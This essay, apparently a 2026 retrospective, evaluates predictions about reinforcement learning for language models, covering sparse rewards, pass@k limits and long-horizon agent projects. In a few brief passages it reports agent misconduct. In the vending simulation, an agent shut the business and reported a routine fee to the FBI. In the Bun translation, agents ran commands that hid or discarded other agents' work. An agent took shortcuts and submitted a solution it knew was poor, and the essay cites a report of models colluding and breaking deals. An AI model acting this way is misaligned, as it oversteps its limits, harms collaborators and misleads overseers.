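The low information content of rewards matters less if the model needs to learn only a little. The best evidence for this comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues (2025). LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to each table of weights $W$:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

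The tables $B$ and $A$ are long and thin, so they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Their width is called the rank. Schulman and colleagues used RL to train Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems. At rank 1, the addition had only 3 million weights, yet the model learned as well when they trained only the addition as when they trained all the model's weights.

They had expected this from the same arithmetic that worried Ord. They used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the model received at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes, so it received at most 5.3 million bits. Ord estimated that pretraining provides 3 bits per token. At that rate, fewer than two million tokens of text would provide as much. If so little information can turn a base model into a reasoning model, the base model must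 already have had most of the skill.

Bridgewater (2026) extends this idea with a method for compressing what a model learned through RL into a few kilobytes. Training such a small addition directly with RL often gives poor results because the reward is too sparse. The researchers therefore first train a "teacher" without a size limit. The small "student" then makes its own attempts, and the teacher gives feedback on every token. The student gets far more training signal this way, but the method requires first training a teacher that can already do the task.

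*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026), an essay whose author had at first agreed with Ord, offers an explicitly speculative explanation. Pretraining supplies far more bits than RL, but most of them are about predicting text and have little to do with completing a given task, whereas the few bits from RL are all about the task. This would explain why RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

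The essay also cites an experiment that many developers have tried: training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token. This provides feedback on every token but works less well than RL. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the only new information in the model's own attempts is that they succeeded, and RL uses the same information.

On either account, RL depends on the training that precedes it. The essay accepts Patel's point that a model must succeed fairly often before RL can teach it much. RL could not teach a model language from scratch, and earlier programs that learned Atari games from nothing needed enormous amounts of play. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of an agent at work, so developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. Some of the effort of training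 models for long tasks has therefore moved from RL to collecting this data.

### Longer tasks from shorter training

The strongest worry about long tasks would be that training gets harder much faster than the tasks get longer. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) offers some reassurance by proving that the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal strategy grows only with the logarithm of their length. Because each episode is also longer, the total work still grows slightly faster than in proportion to length. But the proof covers only problems small enough to list every situation and action in a table, and software projects are too large for that.

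Experiments with small networks suggest the same. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), Hilton and colleagues measured how the computation needed for training grows with network size. *Elastic Horizon* reports their finding that longer tasks change the coefficient of this relationship but not its exponent. Longer tasks therefore multiply the computation needed at every size, but they don't make further growth less worthwhile. How far this applies to agents is uncertain, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that such laws do not exist for arbitrary tasks.

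Agents may also learn to do long tasks by practising short ones. If training raises an agent's success rate on 100-step tasks from 50% to 90%, the agent will also succeed half the time on tasks of about 660 steps, assuming that each step carries the same risk and the agent never recovers from an error. Ord worried that a model would learn little from short tasks it had nearly mastered. Each attempt does give less information, 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate compared with 1 bit at 50%. But a 660-step attempt is 6.6 times as long as a 100-step one, so the agent gets about three times as much information per step from the shorter task.

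The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because Zhao found that the same step can be harder when it is part of a longer task. Short tasks also can't teach everything. An agent that has only worked on hour-long tasks has never had to discover, days into a project, that its original design was wrong.

Few figures have been published on the length of training episodes. Ord wrote in October 2025 that the major laboratories don't usually publish the number of tokens in an episode, so he had to rely on DeepSeek's models. The first version used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher averaged 23 steps per task, which is short by the standards of 2026. METR's time horizons measure finished models, so they can't be used to tell whether an agent that completes a week's work was trained on week-long episodes.

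*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, provides indirect evidence. It estimates that the 50% time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and that a factor of well over 100 is plausible. For a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, a factor of 20 would mean 240 hours, or six working weeks. The author had expected a factor of about four.

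This fits the view that a clear signal matters more than a short episode. But a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post suspected that agents do well on these tasks partly because the tasks are easy to split up and delegate, and that the tasks' true length is closer to a few days or a week. If so, some of the agents' success comes from how they organise the work, and RL on very long episodes was less necessary than assumed in the argument.

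### The verdict on training signal

The strong form of the argument is that long tasks are out of reach for agents trained on sparse rewards. None of its proponents put it quite so flatly. Karpathy came closest, saying that language models needed perhaps three to five more major changes to their training algorithms. A year later, agents could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which refutes the strong form for verifiable software work. Karpathy's own claim cannot be judged, because outsiders don't know how much companies have changed their algorithms since he made it.

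The mechanism behind the strong form of the prediction turned out to be partly wrong. Models that already succeeded some of the time could still learn from sparse rewards, because they needed little information from the reward. Sparse rewards do stop a model from learning if it almost never succeeds, which is why RL needs a capable base model.

The weak form of the prediction is only that long tasks are expensive to train on. Its mechanism still holds, because a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit however developers use it. But its conclusion cannot be scored unless it specifies how expensive. Ord came closest to giving a figure in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, where he compared RL with longer thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind such estimates is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of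 ability falls quickly.

Bio Anchors' predicted dates have turned out to be too late, but probably not because of its horizon lengths. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, says the largest error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. The retrospective also treats METR's results as evidence against the shortest horizon range, since agents have mastered tasks of a few seconds without transforming the world. That seems to confuse how long a task an agent can finish, which METR measures, with how long a model must wait for feedback while it learns, which is Cotra's horizon. A model trained mostly on word-by-word feedback may still be able to work for hours.

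Ord himself expected RL to produce deep skill in the areas that companies chose to train, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in each new GPT model up to GPT-4. The speed-up that Epoch AI found fits this forecast, since it was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Ord did not specify how narrow the gains should be, so this forecast cannot be scored either, but it suggests that success on long software tasks is a poor guide to long tasks of other kinds.

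## The prediction that reinforcement learning could not exceed the base model

RL works only if the base model already succeeds some of the time. In April 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues) made the stronger claim that RL makes a model find good answers more often but does not enable it to solve any problem that its base model could not solve given enough tries. If so, pretraining sets the range of problems an agent can solve, and RL only makes the agent more reliable within that range.

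### Counting the problems a model can solve

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. It measures reliability at $k = 1$ and, at a large $k$, which problems a model can solve at all, if something can pick out the correct answer.

Making exactly $k$ attempts at each problem gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore make a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

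$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts out of $n$, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only failures. If a model makes 10 attempts and gets 2 right, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 53%. Cubing the observed failure rate of 80% and subtracting the result from 1 would give 49%. On average, that shortcut underestimates pass@k.

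Yue and colleagues compared models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained versions were better at $k = 1$, but the original models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$.

The gap also grew during training. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows its scores over the course of training, both on those problems and on others it was not trained on.

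| RL steps | pass@1, practised | pass@256, practised | pass@1, unseen | pass@256, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a simplified example of how the curves can cross, a base model solves each problem in a set 5% of the time. After RL, it solves 80% of the problems half the time and the other 20% never, so its pass@1 rises from 5% to 40%. But the RL-trained model can never solve more than 80% of the set, while the base model solves slightly more than 80% with 32 tries per problem and practically all of it with 256.

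Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Training a model to imitate a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve, which suggests that the limit came from RL and not from the size of the model.

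### The invisible leash

The theoretical version of the claim appeared in July 2025. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, describe RL as a trade-off in which a model earns reward for correct answers and may pay a penalty for moving away from its base model. Let $s$ be the base model's chance of solving a problem, and let $\beta$ be larger when the penalty is weaker. The best solution to the trade-off gives a new chance, $s'$, where

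$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = e^{\beta}\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

RL multiplies the odds of success, so a chance of exactly zero stays at zero. With $\beta = 7$, if the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the trained model solves it slightly more than half the time. For a one-in-a-million problem, the success rate rises only to about one in 900. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that a common family of RL methods cannot make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

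However, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, a language model normally gives every possible word some probability. Every finite answer therefore has a chance above zero, and the theorem does not rule out solving any particular problem. In practice, RL is limited by the number of attempts. The training run in the table made about 230 attempts at each practice problem. A one-in-a-million solution would have had about a 0.02% chance of appearing in that many attempts.

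The formula also doesn't explain why RL-trained models fail some problems that their base models can solve, because under the ideal solution no problem becomes harder. The losses probably occur because real training departs from the ideal. Real training strengthens whichever methods happened to earn rewards, and what a model learns on one problem changes its answers to others.

### Lucky guesses

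Anyone can guess a short answer with enough tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of guessing the right one within 1,024 tries, the number Yue and colleagues used. It would almost certainly succeed within the 8,192 tries that Wu and colleagues allowed.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard questions, which they defined as those a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and it reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of them. On the AIME, it did so on five out of six, excluding one unclear case. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

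Guessing can still greatly inflate other models' scores. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) gave a model 192 tries at each of 50 hard problems before RL, using a prompt that kept it from thinking at length. The model reached the right answer at least once on 24 problems but produced valid reasoning on only eight. In 2025, Wen and colleagues had reported that RL's advantage lasts at large $k$ if only answers with valid reasoning count. *Steepest Paths First* found a similar advantage after 100 steps of RL, but only under the prompt that suppressed thinking. When the original model could think at length, it solved about as wide a range of problems as the RL-trained model had. Guessing had inflated the base model's score in this experiment, but correcting for it did not show that RL had added anything new.

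### Longer training

The runs in the original study were also small. The run in the table used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which is a much larger model. Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model past its base. When they increased the number of attempts per problem in each step from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$.

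ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, tested longer RL training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on several kinds of task, using methods meant to keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. They reported lasting gains in pass@k and concluded that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of the ProRL researchers, then compared ProRL with its starting model on 3,404 questions, allowing between 1,024 and 16,384 tries on most of them. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version raised the success rate on a single try from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it raised the single-try rate from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024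 tries the starting model reached 40% and the trained model 30%.

Those 48 gains are still hard to reconcile with the strict claim. On a few kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of tries tested. The starting model might have caught up with more tries, but the claim is impossible to refute if more tries are always allowed. ProRL also started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues themselves say that such imitation expands a model's range, so RL may have had less to add than it would with a true base model.

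### When RL adds ability

Experiments in 2026 suggest that the result depends on what the model learned before RL and on the kind of task.

Short RL runs on familiar mathematics mostly make a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong on its standard attempt before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each, the original model solved all 29. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that just starting a Qwen3 model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL. In recent work, the original model still overtakes the trained one when both get many tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps. Its pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, but its pass@64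 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, which is equivalent to one problem in thirty.

The effect of RL also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started with a model partway through pretraining. Training it to imitate correct solutions raised its pass@32 a lot, and RL on the same questions then lowered pass@32 slightly. Applying RL directly raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that imitation had already shown the model the solutions, leaving little for RL to discover. On this view, many tests of RL find only sharpening because an earlier stage of training has already produced the available gains.

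RL may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. A model that can apply $f$ and $g$ separately may still fail to apply one to the result of the other. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 paper by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, concluded that RL can teach a model such combinations as new skills.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a similar idea with an agent that searches for information. On pure mathematics, RL did not expand the set of problems the agent could solve, in line with Yue and colleagues. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, the agent could answer a net four more after RL and three more after imitating expert examples. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, it could again answer four more after RL, but four fewer after imitation. The paper's explanation is that the base model already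 made such chained searches occasionally, so RL could reward them. These numbers are small and come from one model with 7 billion weights, a single search tool and 200 training problems.

*KARL* (2026) reported a clearer gain in a larger search agent. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than its starting model's best score in sixteen. This is strong evidence of a practical improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to test the original claim, because Yue and colleagues' curves often crossed only at tens or hundreds of attempts.

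On long tasks, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the agent completes the task 36% of the time. Pass@k with unlimited tries would show no improvement, because the base model also succeeds eventually, but only the trained agent can complete the task in a practical number of attempts.

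### Proofs of open problems

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, although trained models might seem limited to results people had already written down if RL only brings out what pretraining put in. People contributed to each result in different ways.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the Unique Games Conjecture roughly as follows: when a problem requires many constraints to hold at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October along with hundreds of other results, and included a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced the manuscripts. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff guided the model towards the proof. Mathematicians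 including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten advised the company on the release.

A human, Subhash Khot, posed the conjecture, and the proof draws on much earlier human work, but it does more than rearrange that work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a scheme for encoding information, and called the way the code was built alien. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist.

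The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could do this in a number of steps that grows substantially more slowly than $n^2$. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted it on 5 October in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with a method that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

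People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve it, but Claude found only a new partial result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, then worked with Claude on a new approach and released a full proof on 20 November.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then did much of the technical work and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof's timeline covers about six weeks, starting with a mathematical tool that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. As recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus had expected a resolution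 in the 2040s.

The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed the checks, including one run by a separately written checker. Every step had to be valid, so a lucky guess at a short answer can't explain this result or the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

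None of this shows what RL in particular contributed, because the companies have also improved pretraining and their models may have relied heavily on scaffolds. Nobody has measured pass@k on these problems for the underlying base models, and doing so would be infeasible if the base models' success rate were as low as in the 20-step example.

### The verdict on the base model as a ceiling

Yue and colleagues were mostly right about the RL they studied. In short runs on mathematics, RL still makes models more reliable without widening the range of problems they can solve, and sometimes narrows it. The researchers attributed this limit to "current" methods and suggested that much larger runs, or training in which an agent interacts with its surroundings, might do better. The results from search agents fit that suggestion, so they don't count against the forecast.

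The proposed mechanism, that RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, describes many of the experiments well, but later results partly overturn it. The model trained in ProRL solved some questions that its starting model missed after more than a thousand tries, and RL widened the range of problems a small agent could solve with chained searches. Even there, RL seems to have worked by making rare behaviour common, and the disagreement is partly about whether that counts as a new ability.

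The claim cannot be scored if it allows the base model unlimited tries. The base model has some chance of producing any finite answer, so a success after RL could not prove that the base model was incapable of it.

The 2026 proofs refute the practical claim that trained models are confined to known results, at least in fields where proofs can be checked. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest evidence because it relies on a construction that was new to an expert in the field.

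## The prediction that agents would lose track of long projects

Several people expected agents on long projects to forget earlier decisions, repeat work and drift from the goal, because a language model can't read a very long project all at once. It works only from its weights, which normally stay fixed after training, and its context, the text it can see at that moment. A proof of 17 million lines is far too long to fit in that context, and a large software project poses the same problem.

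### No memory between sessions

Patel's version of the claim, from June 2025, was that models do not learn on the job. That October, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he asked Karpathy why agents would need a decade and not a year. Karpathy said that agents could not yet be hired as employees or interns because they lacked intelligence, could not use computers well and had no continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." He thought fixing these problems would take about a decade, an estimate he based on intuition after some 15 years in the field.

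Karpathy compared a model's context to working memory, and the knowledge in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel quantified the difference for a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The weights hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token in its context, some 35 million times as much. The context is therefore much more exact, but a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes of memory.

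Karpathy said people seem to transfer some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep. Models have no equivalent step, so every session starts from the same place. He had also just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot, and had found agents little help. They kept trying to replace his own method for coordinating eight graphics chips with the standard one.

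### The vending machine test

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that models lacked long-term coherence. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested this with a long job made up of easy steps. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers through a search engine, orders goods by email, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine and set prices. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

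The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save information in a scratchpad and two databases. Its score is its net worth at the end, including unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person did the job for five hours.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
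| Person | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The best model beat the person on average, but every model had runs that collapsed, usually after a small misunderstanding. For example, a supplier's email would give a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent would order the machine restocked, before the goods arrived. When the second agent reported that there was nothing to stock, a person would have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them.

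Backlund and Petersson found little sign that a full context caused these breakdowns. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context filled up. This rules out a simple link between longer input and failure, but forgetting could still be a cause, because old messages start to drop out only once the context is full.

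A second experiment gave GPT-4o mini agents 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of context. The agents with more context did worse, which is harder to explain by forgetting. The experiment tested only one weak model, with a few runs per setting, but the result fits Zhao's finding that a longer prompt can make the same step of arithmetic harder. The agents also made poor use of the memory they had. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back.

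### The large software projects of 2026

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he concluded that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In a February post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited better models that could stay coherent through long tasks.

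METR's tests support the same conclusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least sometimes, most of the software tasks that take people more than eight hours. Developers also gave agents much larger projects that would have taken people months or years.

| Project | Size | Time | Cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Over 1 million lines | About a week | – |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 |
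| Translation of Bun from Zig to Rust | 535,496 lines of Zig | 11 days | About $165,000 |

The browser came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents wrote it from scratch. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. Cursor's browser worked but was rough. In comments reproduced in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), Willison mentions a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon floating near a button on Google's home page.

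A compiler turns the text of a program into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one without internet access. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most standard test suites. But the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC, an established compiler, produces with all its optimisations turned off. It also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage was nearly twice the permitted size. Carlini tried hard to fix such faults, but new features and repairs frequently broke something else. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

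The best evidence that the agents' work was usable is the translation into Rust of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimated that the job would have taken a small team a full year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and supplied an unreleased model for the translation. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June. According to an account on Willison's blog, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, and otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

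### How work continues beyond one context

The most obvious remedy is a longer context. The models in the original vending test accepted between 100,000 and 2 million tokens but were allowed to use only 30,000. Standard models compare every new token with all the earlier ones, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. Karpathy mentioned sparse attention, which uses only part of the earlier text, as one way to make contexts very long. Even so, at roughly ten tokens per line, Bun's original code alone would take up more than 5 million tokens.

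A model can also summarise its own history when the context is nearly full, and the scaffold then starts a new context with the summary in place of the old text. Developers can make this part of RL by letting one episode run through several contexts, so that the final reward affects the summaries as well as the other actions. If a summary omits something the model needs later, the attempt is more likely to fail, so training favours summaries that keep what the model will need. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several contexts in this way. A month earlier, Patel had suggested to Karpathy that RL over many sessions might teach models to keep an external memory. Karpathy wasn't convinced, since the model itself would still restart from scratch.

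Written notes can last for a whole project. Each of Carlini's agents began with an empty context, so he told them to keep instructions and progress files up to date for their successors. Agents stuck on a bug often listed the approaches that had failed. Before agents began translating Bun, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for those agents. Unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet's daily summaries, these notes were part of the instructions for later work.

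Tests are a more dependable record, because an agent with no memory of a project can run them and see what still fails. Carlini's agents worked through failing tests one by one. When they started breaking features that had worked before, he added automatic checks to prevent it. Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so about a million checks applied to the Rust version without translation. But Carlini warned that if the tests aren't nearly perfect, the model will solve the wrong problem.

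Splitting a project among several agents reduces how much each one has to keep track of. Cursor first let agents of equal status choose tasks from a shared file. Twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. When Cursor removed that bottleneck, the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them without having to keep track of the whole project, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

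Each new cycle started fresh, which Lin wrote was still necessary from time to time to prevent drift. Karpathy had listed restarting from scratch as a weakness of language models, but in Cursor's system it also helped, because it cleared away whatever had led an agent off course. Sumner used separate contexts for a similar reason. Two reviewing agents, whose only job was to find faults, saw each change but none of the reasoning behind it.

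### How far projects can be divided

These methods work only if someone can divide the project. Cotra argued that this gets easier as projects get longer, and compared a software project of many months to a primary-school test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred very short tasks. A one-day job can be harder to split. For example, someone programming a simple game keeps adjusting both its rules and its graphics, because the rules depend on how the game draws graphics. Cotra also thought that agents could divide work more finely than people do, because they are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation.

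Carlini's compiler partly fits this argument. It took nearly 2,000 sessions, which on average cost about $10 and produced about 50 lines of the finished program each. But the method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with it. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by having GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had compiled, so agents could look for bugs in different groups of files at the same time. A person devised this method, and it required an existing, working compiler to compare with.

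Bun was easier to divide because it already consisted of 1,448 files, but within minutes some agents were running commands that hid or discarded the others' work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. He spent most of the 11 days checking the output and correcting the process. In Cursor's system, agents did the planning themselves, which shows that a person does not have to divide all the work in advance, but the browser they built was the roughest of the three products.

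All these projects had an unusually clear target. A C compiler has to follow a published language standard, and the new Bun had to behave like the old one. Cotra's doubt concerned projects that require people to understand the whole in a way they never fully write down. Cotra reports that a colleague proposed measuring a task by how long a large human team would take to do it. By that measure, translating 1,448 files would be a much shorter task than its total hours suggest, because many people could work on the files at once.

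### What training contributed

METR's results suggest that the choice of scaffold matters little for tasks of up to 30 hours. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain agent loop, with the same model in the more elaborate Claude Code, which prompts the model to keep to-do lists and lets it start helper agents. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, with the same model in Triframe, a scaffold in which several helpers propose and rate every action.

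METR resampled its data many times to see how much the results depended on chance. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

To-do lists did not always help. In one run, Opus 4.5 found at the last of four planned steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it instead of trying another approach. METR's test may be somewhat unfair to the commercial scaffolds, whose designers expect a person to check in during the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though the test had no user.

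Carlini instead varied the model, trying the compiler project with successive Claude 4 models. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. He may have improved the scaffold between attempts, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the differences are large. Lin compared models within Cursor's system and found that GPT-5.2 stayed on task over long runs, whereas Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

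Better models were therefore necessary for these projects, but not sufficient. Carlini's agents could not get past the kernel until he changed the scaffold, while keeping the same model. Lin thought the wording of the prompts mattered more than the model or the scaffold. In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) attributes the turning point of late 2025 to Opus 4.5 and Claude Code together. The comparisons can't show how much of the models' improvement came from RL, because the newer models may also have had better pretraining.

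### Running a business for longer

A harder version of the vending test offers some evidence from outside software. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent's score is the money it has at the end. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the scaffold limits the context to 69,000 tokens and gives the agent tools for notes and reminders.

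In February 2026, Futurism reported average balances of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, both from a start of $500. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, but that model was competing with two others on the same street, so its result is not directly comparable. An agent that gave up after a few weeks could hardly have averaged that much, which suggests that the newer models keep working much longer than those of early 2025.

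The agents still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, nearly eight times Opus 4.6's balance. But the company calculated this figure rather than taking it from a person's attempt, and an agent can fall short of it by bargaining badly or choosing the wrong products without losing track of the project. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

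Evidence from real shops is also hard to interpret. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says that the first phase was unprofitable and that the business later improved. By then the shop had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles, all introduced together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

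### The verdict on long projects

For well-specified software, later results showed that the prediction was wrong about tasks of up to about a working week, the length that the best models of late 2026 can finish, and only partly wrong about projects of several months. Agents completed such projects, but they relied on tests, notes and a division of labour that people had largely designed, and the original claim did not allow for such help. Agents also still get most of the way through some tasks without finishing them. In November 2026, the top-ranked agent on Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) fully solved 40% of 30 programming tasks, although its attempts got 81% of the way on average.

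The explanation behind the prediction was also partly wrong. Between sessions, the agents in these projects still kept only what they had written down. That was enough when code, notes and tests recorded everything that mattered, but Patel's point may still apply to knowledge that people pick up on the job and never record.

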